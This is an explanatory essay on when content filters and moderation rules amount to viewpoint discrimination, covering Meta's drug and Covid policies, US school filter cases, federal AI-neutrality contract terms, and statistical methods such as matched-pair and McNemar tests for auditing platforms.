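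EFF asked people to submit cases, and people whose posts stayed up had no reason to respond. The collection therefore shows that errors occur and that similar ones recur, but not how often. In EFF's later comment to the Oversight Board in *Prescription Drugs in Pregnancy and Childbirth*, Pinsof and York (2026) call over-enforcement "rampant", a stronger claim than nearly 100 submitted cases can support.

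Reports differ on how TikTok handled a video in which the creator Brenna Miller unpacked a package of abortion pills. Ortutay reported that TikTok removed the video, gave Miller no way to appeal, and restored it in May 2025. Buckley, writing a few weeks after Ortutay, reported that Miller first appealed successfully and that TikTok later deleted the video permanently.

Surveys have a related weakness. Buckley cites one by the Center for Intimacy Justice in which 63% of reproductive-rights advocates, health organisations, sex educators and businesses reported that Meta had removed some of their content. That is a share of respondents, not of posts. If a platform wrongly removes a share *e* of posts, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that a user with *n* posts loses at least one is:

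1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

For an invented organisation with 500 posts and an error rate of 0.2%, the chance is also 63%. A low error rate could therefore produce the survey's result, and so could a much higher one if respondents posted less often. Some of the reported removals may also have been correct.

Meta could answer the question by having independent reviewers check a random sample of decisions about medicines. The Oversight Board asked Meta to regularly assess how accurately its reviewers apply this policy. Meta replied in 2023 that it already tracked removals and restorations, but those figures mostly cover mistakes that someone contests.

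### News and personal stories about medicines

Meta has applied the same drug rule to posts unrelated to abortion. The Oversight Board's *Medicine-Related News in Malaysia* (2026) concerns six posts by a Chinese-language newspaper about subjects such as drug prices, customs duties and Donald Trump's policy on the cost of medicines. Each had a picture of pills or of a named drug. Meta removed all six as breaches of its restricted-goods policy and took down the newspaper's whole Facebook page. After the Board selected the cases, Meta agreed that the newspaper had not tried to sell or request anything, and restored the posts and the page. The policy's wording did not cause the removals, because it expressly allows news.

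The policy's wording is more to blame in a case about childbirth. In February 2026 an Instagram user described the drugs she had taken for nausea in pregnancy and the fentanyl that, she said, medical staff gave her during labour. Meta's *Prescription Drugs in Pregnancy and Childbirth* explains that an automated system detected the post and a human reviewer removed it for admitting to the use of a high-risk drug. Another review upheld the decision. Meta later called it an error, because adults may see posts in which people admit to using prescription drugs. But fentanyl is both a prescription drug and one of the policy's examples of a high-risk drug. The policy has no rule for deciding which section applies to such a drug, and the reviewers unsurprisingly chose the stricter one.

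In *Post asking for Insulin in Mexico*, Meta also said it was an error to remove a video of an elderly person with a sign in Spanish, "Trading wellness chocolate for insulin". If insulin counts as a prescription drug, the sign literally proposes a trade that the rule forbids. The rule exempts some requests that discuss whether people can afford or obtain a medicine, but the exemption does not mention trades. A reviewer who followed the text could have removed the video in good faith.

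Meta has closed one such gap. During Sri Lanka's economic crisis in 2022, a medical trade union posted a request for donated medicines because hospitals were running out. Meta found that the post violated its restricted-goods policy but left it up as an exception, according to the Oversight Board's *Sri Lanka pharmaceuticals* (2023). The current policy expressly allows people to donate prescription drugs during a natural disaster or an economic, health or societal crisis.

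The platform still has reason to ban drug sales. The Oversight Board's *Promoting ketamine for non FDA approved treatments* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal review that found more than 2,100 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in four weeks that promoted prescription drugs in questionable ways, such as describing benefits without risks. An association of pharmacy regulators told the Board that it took less than a minute to find several posts offering or showing ketamine for recreational use. Buyers of such drugs risk injury and fraud. But the platform can reduce its mistaken removals of storage advice and news about prices while still banning all sales.

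### The origin of Covid-19

On 8 February 2021 Facebook extended the list of false claims about Covid-19 that it would remove. The additions included the claims that the disease was "man-made or manufactured" and that vaccines cause autism. Facebook said it had consulted health organisations, including the World Health Organization (WHO).

Unlike a ban on sales, this definition prohibits a specific claim as false, so a post could break the rule without offering, threatening or instructing anything. The public argument also included the theory that a natural virus leaked from a laboratory, for example by infecting a researcher who was studying it. The rule's literal wording did not cover that theory, but a moderator or classifier could easily have confused it with the claim that someone had made the virus.

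The evidence was less settled than the rule implied. In March 2021 the WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses about the origin remained open, although an international team had just called a laboratory incident extremely unlikely. In May, 18 scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that both a natural origin and a laboratory accident remained viable and needed proper investigation. On 26 May President Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to report on the question within 90 days. Facebook dropped the entry the same day, citing continuing investigations and consultations with public health experts. It did not say how many posts it had removed in the meantime.

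The claim may well be false, even though Facebook reversed its ban. That August, most US intelligence agencies judged, with low confidence, that the virus had not been genetically engineered, and they disagreed about whether the first infection came from an animal or a laboratory. Facebook's mistake was to define the claim as proven false, which meant that even a perfect classifier would have removed every post that made it.

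There is a good argument for removing some false medical claims quickly. Someone who reads that drinking bleach cures an infection could be badly hurt before anybody corrects the claim, and the evidence against it is overwhelming. The claim about the virus's origin did not put readers in that kind of danger, and the evidence against it was not overwhelming. It might have increased hostility towards Chinese people or distrust of health officials, but those harms are less direct, and a platform could remove actual abuse under its rules on hate.

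From 2020 YouTube used a definition that depended on official advice, barring claims about Covid-19 that contradicted the WHO or local health authorities. This let the rule change with the advice, but it also made disagreement with the authorities a violation, even on public policy. In April 2021 YouTube removed a recorded discussion in which Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and several scientists questioned whether children should wear masks, saying that the video contradicted the authorities' consensus on masks. That decision was defensible under the rule as written, so the definition itself kept viewers from seeing a governor discuss his own state's policy.

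YouTube had retired its remaining Covid-specific rules by December 2024. In September 2025, its parent company told a committee of the US House of Representatives that YouTube would give a chance to return to creators it had banned for repeatedly violating Covid-19 and election rules that were no longer in force.

Meta's restricted-goods policy still has a milder version of the same problem. To limit misleading health claims, Meta hides from under-18s any claim to cure one of 11 conditions it lists as incurable or terminal, even if a health professional or organisation makes the claim. Fraudsters sell false cures for many of these conditions, but one entry is simply "Cancer", and doctors cure many cancers, including most cases of the most common childhood leukaemia. A 16-year-old with that disease might be unable to see a hospital's accurate post about the chance of a cure.

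## When does a broad category amount to viewpoint discrimination?

Two American school districts turned on web filter categories that, like a ban on selling guns or drugs, didn't mention any political side. In both districts, students could read one side of a public dispute but had trouble reading the other.

### A "sexuality" list in Missouri

The Camdenton school district in Missouri filtered its computers with URL Blacklist, a free collection of website lists sorted by subject. It turned on the lists for "advertisements", "pornography", "mixed adult" and "sexuality". Federal law requires schools to keep children from seeing obscene or harmful images, and the district said this was its only aim. PFLAG, an organisation for the families and friends of gay people, joined three other website publishers and an anonymous student in suing the district.

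The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri's *PFLAG v. Camdenton R-III School District* (2012) traces the viewpoint discrimination to how URL Blacklist built its sexuality list. The list drew on DMOZ, a directory that volunteers compiled to guide people to good websites. DMOZ had one heading for "sexuality" and another for "gay, lesbian, and bisexual", with subheadings such as history, law and politics. More than 99% of the sites under each heading were on URL Blacklist's sexuality list. URL Blacklist generally put sites hostile to gay people under "religion", which the district did not block, but it put Evangelicals Concerned, a religious site that supported gay people, under sexuality.

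The plaintiffs took 41 pro-LGBT sites that URL Blacklist blocked and tested them on five filters designed for schools, none of which blocked any of the sites. In a second test, of 500 sexually explicit sites, URL Blacklist let 150 through and a rival product, CIPAFilter, let 16 through, according to the Student Press Law Center's *Court orders Mo. district to stop blocking pro-LGBT websites* (2012). CIPAFilter also classed only 2.4% of the sites on the sexuality list as material that the law requires schools to block.

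The overlap with DMOZ is the best of this evidence because it covers almost an entire directory of gay sites. The rest is weaker. CIPAFilter's developer ran the 500-site test and supplied the 2.4% figure, so he was comparing a competitor's product with his own. The plaintiffs chose the 41 sites because URL Blacklist blocked them, so that test shows that the blocks were unnecessary but not how common they were.

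The district pointed out that some supportive sites were open and that students could ask it to unblock others. It had received about 2,000 requests in five or six years and granted around 80% of them, normally within a day. The court replied that URL Blacklist might have failed to categorise the open sites, since it had missed so much pornography. The request system did not solve the problem either, because only students seeking one viewpoint had to wait and risk being identified. The form suggested a username based on the student's real name, and the anonymous student feared that asking would bring more taunting.

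The court also found that the district intended to discriminate. The direct evidence included a school board member's stated concern about students reading that "it's okay to be gay". The court also relied on the district's response to two warning letters from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that explained the filter's effect. The district unblocked the four sites named in the letters and did nothing more.

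In an earlier case, a plurality of the Supreme Court allowed public libraries to filter out pornography as a subject, provided the choice was reasonable. The Missouri court wrote that it would have applied the same lenient standard if Camdenton had excluded everything about gay issues. Because the district excluded only one side, it had to show that its filter was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. The filter failed that test because it missed 30% of the pornography.

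On 15 February 2012 the court issued a preliminary injunction that gave the district 30 days to stop using the filter as configured and barred any replacement that discriminated against supportive sites. Because the injunction was preliminary, the court's findings were not binding at a later trial. The district could comply by buying another filter or by adding DMOZ's gay and lesbian sites to its list of permitted ones. The journalist Lisa Keen reported that, according to the ACLU, the vendor Lightspeed Systems had agreed to modify its school filter, which also blocked supportive sites.

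### A gun-control debate in Connecticut

A lawyer for the Camdenton plaintiffs told the Student Press Law Center that the reasoning would protect any viewpoint that was unpopular in a district. Two years later, a student found a similar pattern with the politics reversed.

In May 2014 Andrew Lampart, a senior at Nonnewaug High School in Woodbury, Connecticut, was preparing for a class debate on gun control. He told the local television station FOX61 that the school's filter blocked the National Rifle Association (NRA) but let him read Moms Demand Action and the Newtown Action Alliance, which campaign for stricter gun laws. NRA-ILA's *Web of Deceit?* (2014), from the association's lobbying arm, adds that the filter blocked other gun-rights groups as well. Lampart then tried other subjects. Reason's *Keep Away* (2014) gives the results:

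| Dispute | Blocked | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | NRA | Gun-control groups |
| State parties | Republicans | Democrats |
| Abortion | Opponents' sites | Supporters' sites |
| Religion | Christian sites, including the Vatican's | Islamic sites |

The school and the vendor gave different explanations. The superintendent said that efforts to screen out "hate speech" had unintentionally blocked conservative and Christian sites (Case, 2014). The school board blamed "how the parameters were set in the filtering criteria" and said it was confident the problem had been fixed, according to the Catholic League's *School That Blocked Websites Fails Again*. Dell, which made the filter, denied setting it up to block a particular perspective. Dell said in a statement, also quoted by the Catholic League, that the filter came with the category "Politics/Advocacy Groups" switched off and that the school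 "actively turned it on".

Dell's account best fits the other reports about the settings. The Connecticut Senate Republicans' *Internet access for students should not be biased in any way* lists politics and advocacy among the blocked categories, along with weapons, abortion, religion and humour. Both the Catholic League and the Republicans criticised the school, but a list that includes humour and games does not look like an attempt to stop hate speech.

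The settings alone can't explain the results, though. A politics category should include both state parties, and a religion category should include Islam. Either the filter's ratings included only one party in the category, or someone had manually unblocked some sites. In the first case, the school over-blocked by choosing to block politics, and faulty ratings then made the blocking one-sided. The district apologised at the end of June (Tuccille, 2014, *CT School District Apologizes For Blocking Conservative Websites*).

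### How filing divides opponents

A filter that blocks by category can favour one side of a dispute if it files the two sides differently. In this invented example, a filter has sorted 100 websites that support gay people and 100 hostile ones, each into a single category:

| Category | Supportive sites | Hostile sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 90 | 10 |
| Religion | 5 | 80 |
| Politics | 5 | 10 |

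If a school blocks only sexuality, its students lose 90% of the supportive sites and 10% of the hostile ones. In general, with *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ for the shares of each side's sites in category *k*, the gap is:

gap = Σ (*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ), summed over the blocked categories

Here the gap is 80 percentage points. The school could reduce it to 5 points by also blocking the religion category, but students would then lose 95% of the supportive sites and 90% of the hostile ones. A filter can become more neutral by blocking more lawful speech, so viewpoint discrimination and over-blocking are separate problems.

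Filters could separate the two sides of gun politics in the same way. A filter may file a gun owners' association's website under weapons because it covers rifles, training and shooting matches, but file a gun-control group's website under politics or charity because it covers bills and victims. The wording of a definition can encourage this split. For example, the word "associations" in Microsoft's evaluators describes a group of gun owners better than a campaign against guns.

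Classifiers that score each text separately may divide opponents less sharply than lists of websites do, because both sides use the word "gun".

### Who has to be neutral

The First Amendment binds public schools because they are part of government, but it did not bind the maker of URL Blacklist, a private individual in Britain. The plaintiffs sued the school district and its superintendent, and the court held the district responsible for continuing to use a product whose effects it knew. A public body therefore can't escape its duty of neutrality by buying a filter built on someone else's categories.

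Private companies have no duty to treat viewpoints equally. Texas and Florida tried to change this in 2021 with laws that limited how large platforms moderate posts, and the Texas law barred removals based on viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, much as a newspaper editor does. On that reasoning, a state may not make a platform carry posts just to create what the state considers a better balance of opinion.

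In *Moody*, the Court sent both cases back without finally deciding whether either law was valid, because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. It also left open whether the same protection applies to a feed based only on users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett asked whether any person has made an expressive choice when a company asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool decides what is hateful. A company that writes a detailed category definition and checks the results has a stronger claim to have made such a choice than a company that supplies a single word.

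### Neutrality as a term of federal contracts

The US government can also influence private companies as a customer. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a vendor breaks the contract and does not fix the problem, the agency can end the contract, and the vendor must then pay for removing the model.

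The word "intentionally" matters for broad harm categories. If a weapons filter unintentionally blocks questions about a gun owners' association more often than questions about its opponents, the developer has probably not encoded a partisan judgment. An agency could still argue that the model is not a neutral tool.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office's guidance to agencies on applying the order, repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the mention of DEI. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) describes it as closer to ordinary guidance for high-risk contracts, although David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had said the order was mainly aimed at DEI. Agencies must obtain a model's usage policy, documentation, user guides and a way to report biased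 answers. They may also ask which outputs a vendor restricts with "content moderation and safety filters" and request the results of tests that use pairs of political prompts. With that information, an agency could discover a subject-based category before buying the product. The guidance exempts national security systems, though it encourages them to comply, and it expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

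Agencies turned the guidance into contract terms during 2026. In May, the Department of Energy instructed its contracting officers through *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, rewrote its terms repeatedly. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), named DEI as a dogma and barred AI systems from refusing government requests on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The second rule could have overridden a vendor's harm categories, whichever political side they affected.

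A later draft kept the neutrality principles but dropped the demand, made alongside the DEI example, that systems serve "all lawful purposes". EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organisations objected that GSA had not defined terms such as "objectivity" or explained how to measure them. Without definitions or measures, the government could judge compliance by its own tests and pressure developers to suit whichever administration was in power. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that large technology companies also objected to the principles.

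GSA's final version removed most of the neutrality language, including the ban on partisan judgments. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and may suspend a model at any time. This only partly answers EPIC's objection, because the government keeps broad discretion even though the contractor's duty is clearer. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), gives an effective date of 19 October and expects formal rulemaking to follow.

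The next day, by contrast, the Pentagon issued a memo with model contract language for enforcing both of the order's principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Buyers can adapt this language to the risk of each purchase.

Two rulings on Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, concern the related question of when the government may stop buying from an AI company that disagrees with it. On 27 August 2026, a judge ruled that the Trump administration had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. A month later, a federal appeals court rejected the company's free-speech claim in another case. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) explains that the majority found the Pentagon had excluded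 Anthropic because the company refused a contract term allowing "all lawful uses", not because of its advocacy.

Neither ruling decided whether the government may require a model to be ideologically neutral. A challenge to such a requirement would have to address the government's wide freedom to choose what it buys. Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule* reported that in October a Maryland judge declined to block a different order, which requires contractors to disavow "racially discriminatory DEI activities". Challengers could reply that an order against ideological bias should not single out one side's ideas as its example of dogma.

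### The human-rights test

International human-rights law offers another standard. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty of 1966, allows a state to restrict expression only if the restriction passes three tests:

- **Legality.** People can find the rule and understand what it forbids.
- **Legitimate aim.** The rule protects something the treaty lists, such as other people's rights, public order or public health.
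- **Necessity and proportionality.** The restriction is needed for that aim, no milder measure would do, and the benefit justifies the loss of speech.

The treaty binds only states, but under the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should respect human rights too. The Oversight Board uses the three tests to judge Meta's removals, and it objected to the ban on "shaheed" largely on grounds of proportionality.

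Camdenton's filter would do badly under this standard. A school librarian testified that URL Blacklist had no clear criteria and did not disclose who categorised the sites, so the filter would struggle to meet the legality requirement. Protecting children from pornography is a legitimate aim, but another filter did this better while blocking less, so the sexuality list was not necessary.

This conclusion does not require comparing supportive sites with hostile ones. A school that blocked every site about gay people, whether supportive or hostile, might be viewpoint-neutral and still fail the human-rights test. The human-rights test is therefore often more useful than the viewpoint-neutrality test for over-broad categories.

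International human rights law allows some restrictions on viewpoint that US law does not. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The United States ratified the treaty with a reservation to that article because American law protects much hateful speech. A company that follows the treaty could therefore justify a narrow rule against incitement that a US government agency could not impose.

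### Unequal rules and unequal effects

People who agree that a filter should be neutral can still disagree about how to tell when it isn't. Some hold that unequal effects are enough. A student who can't read the NRA's website loses the same information whether an administrator planned the block or a careless rating caused it. Outsiders can rarely prove intent, and with a trained classifier there may be no intent to prove. Requiring proof of motive would also reward companies for not checking their results.

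The other camp replies that a fair rule can affect groups unequally if they behave differently. Suppose gun owners and gun-control supporters each write 1,000 posts, and 50 of the gun owners' posts illegally offer rifles for private sale, compared with five of the gun-control supporters' posts. A perfect filter for illegal offers would remove ten times as many posts from the gun owners. To equalise the removals, a platform would have to leave up some illegal offers or delete lawful posts by gun-control supporters.

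American constitutional law mostly takes the second position. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), the Supreme Court considered an injunction that restricted only anti-abortion protesters at a Florida clinic. It held that this alone did not make the injunction viewpoint discrimination, because those protesters had broken an earlier court order. *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014) concerned a Massachusetts law that kept most people 35 feet from the entrances of abortion clinics. The majority treated the law as neutral even though it mainly hindered opponents of abortion. They still struck it down because it restricted much more speech than necessary. Justice Scalia thought the law's real purpose was to suppress one side's speech.

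The argument from behaviour is strong for definitions based on conduct and much weaker for those based on subject. If a rule bans threats, an operator can defend unequal removals by showing that one side made more threats. If a rule covers anything about weapons, showing that one side wrote more about weapons explains the gap but doesn't justify blocking the posts. The operator has to justify the category itself. The Camdenton school district could not do this, because the only thing it said it wanted to block was pornography, and the supportive sites weren't pornographic.

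A fair comparison therefore measures what share of lawful, harmless texts from each side the filter blocks. Even a large difference between those rates doesn't prove a motive. Nonnewaug's ratings, for example, could have been careless. But the difference does show that the filter treats the sides unequally for some reason other than rule-breaking, which gives readers on the side blocked more often a fair complaint. The operator's response is better evidence of intent. Camdenton kept its filter after two warnings, although alternatives were available that blocked more pornography and none of the 41 sites.

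## How is viewpoint neutrality tested, and what have tests of platforms found?

If neutrality means equal effects, the test compares the share of each side's posts that a filter flags. If it means equal rules, the test makes that comparison only among posts that equally break, or equally follow, the rules.

### Equal flag rates or equal rules

Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, take formal versions of both standards from research on fair algorithms. The first is called independence and the second separation:

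independence: Pr(flag | side A) = Pr(flag | side B)

separation: Pr(flag | side A, *J*) = Pr(flag | side B, *J*), for every value of *J*

Here *J* stands for whatever can justify a removal, such as hate speech. In the simplest case, *J* indicates only whether a post breaks the rules. Separation then requires the filter to have the same recall and false-positive rate on both sides.

In these invented figures, side A breaks the rules more often than side B:

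| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Posts that break the rules | 1,000 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged (90%) | 900 | 270 |
| Harmless posts | 9,000 | 9,700 |
| Of these, flagged (2%) | 180 | 194 |
| All flags | 1,080 | 464 |
| Share of posts flagged | 10.8% | 4.6% |

The filter fails independence, because it flags side A's posts more than twice as often, but it passes separation exactly. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the shares of each side's posts that break the rules, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate, the gap between the flag rates is:

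gap = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)(*r* − *f*) = (0.10 − 0.03)(0.90 − 0.02) = 6.2 percentage points

If the sides break the rules at different rates, a filter that passes separation can close this gap only by making *r* equal to *f*. It would then flag the same share of harmless posts as of harmful ones, which would make it useless.

Side B could still find apparent evidence of bias in the table, because 42% of its flags are mistakes, compared with 17% of side A's. Someone who checked what share of each side's removals were wrong would conclude that the filter is harder on side B, even though a harmless post from either side has the same 2% chance of being flagged.

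Separation is usually the fairer standard for a rule against threats or incitement. But if *J* only records whether a post breaks the platform's own rules, neither separation nor precision can detect a definition that is too broad. To detect one, a tester has to judge the posts by an outside standard, such as whether they are lawful and threaten nobody.

### A matched-pair test

A matched pair controls for *J* by design. The tester writes two texts that are equally lawful and equally polite but take opposite sides, then runs both through the filter. (Researchers test chatbots with similar pairs of prompts.) An invented test of 400 pairs about guns might give these results:

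| | Gun-control text flagged | Gun-control text passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gun-rights text flagged | 60 | 36 |
| Gun-rights text passed | 14 | 290 |

The filter flags 96 of the 400 gun-rights texts, or 24%, and 74 of the gun-control texts, or 18.5%. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired yes-or-no results, asks whether chance could explain the difference. It ignores the 350 pairs in which both texts got the same result and looks only at the 50 that split. If the filter were indifferent to the side, each of those 50 would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The statistic is:

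(36 − 14)² / (36 + 14) = 484 / 50 = 9.68

A neutral filter would produce a value this large only about twice in a thousand tests (*p* ≈ 0.002), so chance is a poor explanation. The size of the gap is less certain, with an estimate of 5.5 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 9.

The pairing matters a great deal here because some phrasings are likely to set off the filter whichever side uses them, and pairing removes that source of noise. An ordinary test comparing 96 flags out of 400 with 74 out of 400, as if the texts were unrelated, would give a *p* of about 0.06, and many researchers would report no significant difference.

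### What the test can miss

A second invented filter flags both texts in 300 pairs, only the gun-rights text in 20, only the gun-control text in another 20, and neither in the remaining 60. It flags 80% of the texts on each side. McNemar's statistic is (20 − 20)² / 40 = 0, the best possible score, even though the filter blocks most discussion of guns. Separation doesn't detect this overblocking either, because a false-positive rate of 80% on both sides satisfies it.

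The tester can fix this by adding a third text to each pair that makes the same kind of argument about an everyday subject. For example, "The council should repeal the parking ban" could accompany a pair about repealing or keeping a rifle ban. If the filter flags 3% of the parking texts and 80% of the gun texts on each side, writing about guns raises the risk of being flagged by 77 percentage points.

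Opposite biases can also cancel out. A filter might flag gun-rights texts 10 percentage points more often than gun-control texts, and texts for abortion rights 10 points more often than texts against them. A tester who grouped all these texts as "conservative" or "progressive" would find no difference, so reporting each subject separately is safer.

Tone is harder to control. "Guns in the home protect children" and "Guns in the home kill children" differ by only one word, but a filter may react to "kill" regardless of the position expressed. Replacing it would make the pair more even but less like the real debate, since people who want stricter gun laws often write about deaths. A good test therefore includes both closely matched pairs and ordinary arguments from each side. Matched pairs, such as "Congress should repeal the rifle ban" and "Congress should keep the rifle ban", show whether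 the position alone makes a difference, while ordinary arguments show what real users experience. If a filter treats both sides alike in the matched pairs but not in the ordinary arguments, it is probably reacting to vocabulary, though the side it flags more often is still worse off.

The two texts in a pair can also differ in how extreme they are. "Lower the age limit for buying rifles" does not match "Confiscate every rifle", and a tester may not notice this when the more moderate text expresses the tester's own view. One remedy is to have supporters of both sides rate how extreme each text is before anyone sees the filter's results, and to drop pairs whose two texts get very different ratings.

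Tests on real posts have no such pairs, so somebody has to decide which posts break the rules. If the judges are biased, a filter that shares their bias can look perfect. In another invented example, each side writes 1,000 posts, of which 100 really break the rules, but the judges dislike side A and also label 50 of its 900 harmless posts as violations. A filter trained on their labels flags 150 posts from side A and 100 from side B. Measured against those labels it makes no mistakes, so it passes separation, even though it wrongly flags 5.6% of side A's harmless posts and none of side B's. To check for this, researchers can repeat the analysis using only judges from the side that receives more flags.

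### Comments that vanished from YouTube

Jiang and colleagues applied both criteria to YouTube, using 2018 data on 84,068 comments from 258 political videos. They checked for the comments again about five months later and treated any that had disappeared as moderated. They classified each comment by the political leaning of the video's publisher.

YouTube failed the independence test, because comments under right-leaning videos were more likely to disappear. But those comments also contained significantly more swear words, and the videos had more dislikes, which might lead to more user reports. To test separation, the researchers gave each comment a propensity score, which is the estimated probability that it belonged to a video of a given leaning, given its language and the video's other features. They then compared comments with similar scores under left-leaning and right-leaning videos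 and found no significant difference in how likely they were to disappear.

The researchers also tested how much their result depended on their assumptions. It would still hold if the fact-checkers whose verdicts they used were slightly biased, or if users had deleted their own comments. More extreme assumptions did produce differences, but some disadvantaged the left and others the right.

The study is good evidence that a raw gap in removals can mislead, but weaker evidence that YouTube was neutral. It classifies videos rather than commenters as left or right, and people often comment on videos they disagree with. It also uses a broad list of features that can justify a gap, including whether a video is politically extreme, which the researchers judged from the same scores they used for left and right. If YouTube had removed more comments under strongly partisan videos merely because the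 videos were partisan, the test would have treated this as justified.

The list also includes words for countries and places in the United States. Suppose comments under right-leaning videos mentioned Mexico more often, and a filter removed comments for mentioning Mexico. The test would adjust for the word and find no bias, so it could miss a subject-based definition that affected one side more.

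### Unequal sanctions and unequal behaviour

Later research supports the idea that the sides behave differently. *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* (Jackson, 2025) collects fourteen scholars' responses to the US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry. One of the scholars, Paul Barrett of New York University, describes a 2024 *Nature* paper by Mosleh and colleagues, which found that platforms were more likely to remove posts or suspend accounts of Donald Trump's supporters and other conservatives than those of Joe Biden's supporters and other liberals. The paper also found that conservatives shared more low-quality news.

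In the paper's check described above, Republicans decided what counted as falsehoods and low-quality information, and according to Barrett, conservatives still shared more of both. Fact-checkers and academics may lean left and rate conservative outlets too harshly, but this result makes such bias a much less convincing explanation for the difference in sharing.

The difference in sharing shows that a politically neutral rule could have produced the gap in sanctions, but it doesn't establish why platforms punished the accounts. Sharing a low-quality news source is lawful and often breaks no platform rule. To test separation directly, researchers would need to know which rule each suspended account broke and how many similar accounts on the other political side were not suspended.

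Rules on vaccine misinformation were more clearly bound to affect one side more than the other. David Broniatowski of George Washington University told Jackson that Facebook's misinformation policies led it to remove vaccine-sceptical accounts at 2.13 times the rate of pro-vaccine accounts. The sceptical accounts were more likely to lean right, although the policies did not mention politics. Broniatowski attributes the results to flawed enforcement rather than political bias, partly because Facebook also seems to have removed some pro-vaccine content.

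These findings may no longer describe current systems. Przemyslaw Grabowicz, another of the fourteen, argued that platforms have loosened their moderation practices and rely more on notes written by users, so nobody knows whether they now moderate one side more than the other.

### A referendum in Australia

In 2023 Australians voted on whether to create the Voice, an Indigenous body to advise parliament. Reset Tech's *Is political content over- or under-moderated?* tests how TikTok, Facebook and X treated content from the Yes and No campaigns. The researchers looked for posts the platforms had wrongly removed, demoted or labelled, and for misleading posts they had failed to act on.

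The researchers found little over-blocking, with rates from 0.25% on Facebook to 2% on X, and they expected their methods to overestimate it. X may have wrongly acted against content supporting the No side more often than content supporting the Yes side. The platforms left up far more misinformation than the amount of content they wrongly restricted. They took no action on 75% to 100% of the misinformation in the test, depending on the platform and the type of claim. This included false statements about how the election worked, which the platforms left up even after learning that they were there, although the statements broke their own rules. The researchers found no political bias in these failures.

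A platform that removes almost nothing treats both campaigns alike, so it would pass a matched-pair test, as would a filter that blocks 80% of each side's content. The result is reassuring about over-blocking during one campaign, but it is little evidence of what the same platforms would do if they enforced their rules more strictly.

Besides removing posts, a platform can favour a viewpoint through what it recommends. The researchers reported that Facebook's video recommendations seemed to favour No content by a factor of five, a much larger difference than any they found in moderation.

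### Half a million observations from 67 accounts

Many users complain that platforms quietly show their posts to fewer people, a practice known as shadow banning. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, tested this claim in April 2026. They followed 67 accounts that took opposing sides on Donald Trump, on Israel and Palestine, or on US immigration enforcement, and recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos every hour, for a total of 556,946 observations. They measured reach as views per 1,000 followers.

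When the researchers pooled the hourly figures, the sides appeared to differ enormously. For Israel and Palestine, the probability of such a gap arising by chance was less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰. But when they reduced each account to a single typical value and compared the accounts, the gap disappeared on all three topics.

The pooled calculation went wrong because it counted the same information many times. A video's view count at 3 p.m. is nearly the same as at 2 p.m., so the second reading adds almost nothing. The researchers calculated that the 173,050 hourly readings on the three topics contained about as much information as 960 independent videos, and those videos came from only a few dozen accounts. They then shuffled the political labels among the accounts 3,000 times, which removed any real effect of opinion. A sound test should give a false positive in about 5% of such shuffles. The comparison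 of accounts did so in 4%, and the pooled comparison in 95%.

The sides also differed in ways unrelated to opinion. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israeli one, and large accounts tend to get fewer views per follower. Pro-Palestinian accounts posted mostly in Arabic. The researchers also typically collected pro-Israeli videos 128 hours after publication, compared with less than an hour for pro-Palestinian ones.

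The same counting error could spoil the matched-pair test of gun texts. A tester might produce the 400 pairs by putting 20 different names into each of 20 sentence templates. If results within a template have a correlation *ρ* and each template supplies *m* pairs, the tester should divide McNemar's statistic by roughly:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

The 400 tests come from only twenty templates, so they are not independent, and the statistic has to be divided to correct for this. With *m* = 20 and *ρ* = 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, which lowers the statistic from 9.68 to 0.92 and raises *p* to about 0.34. The result is then no longer evidence of bias.

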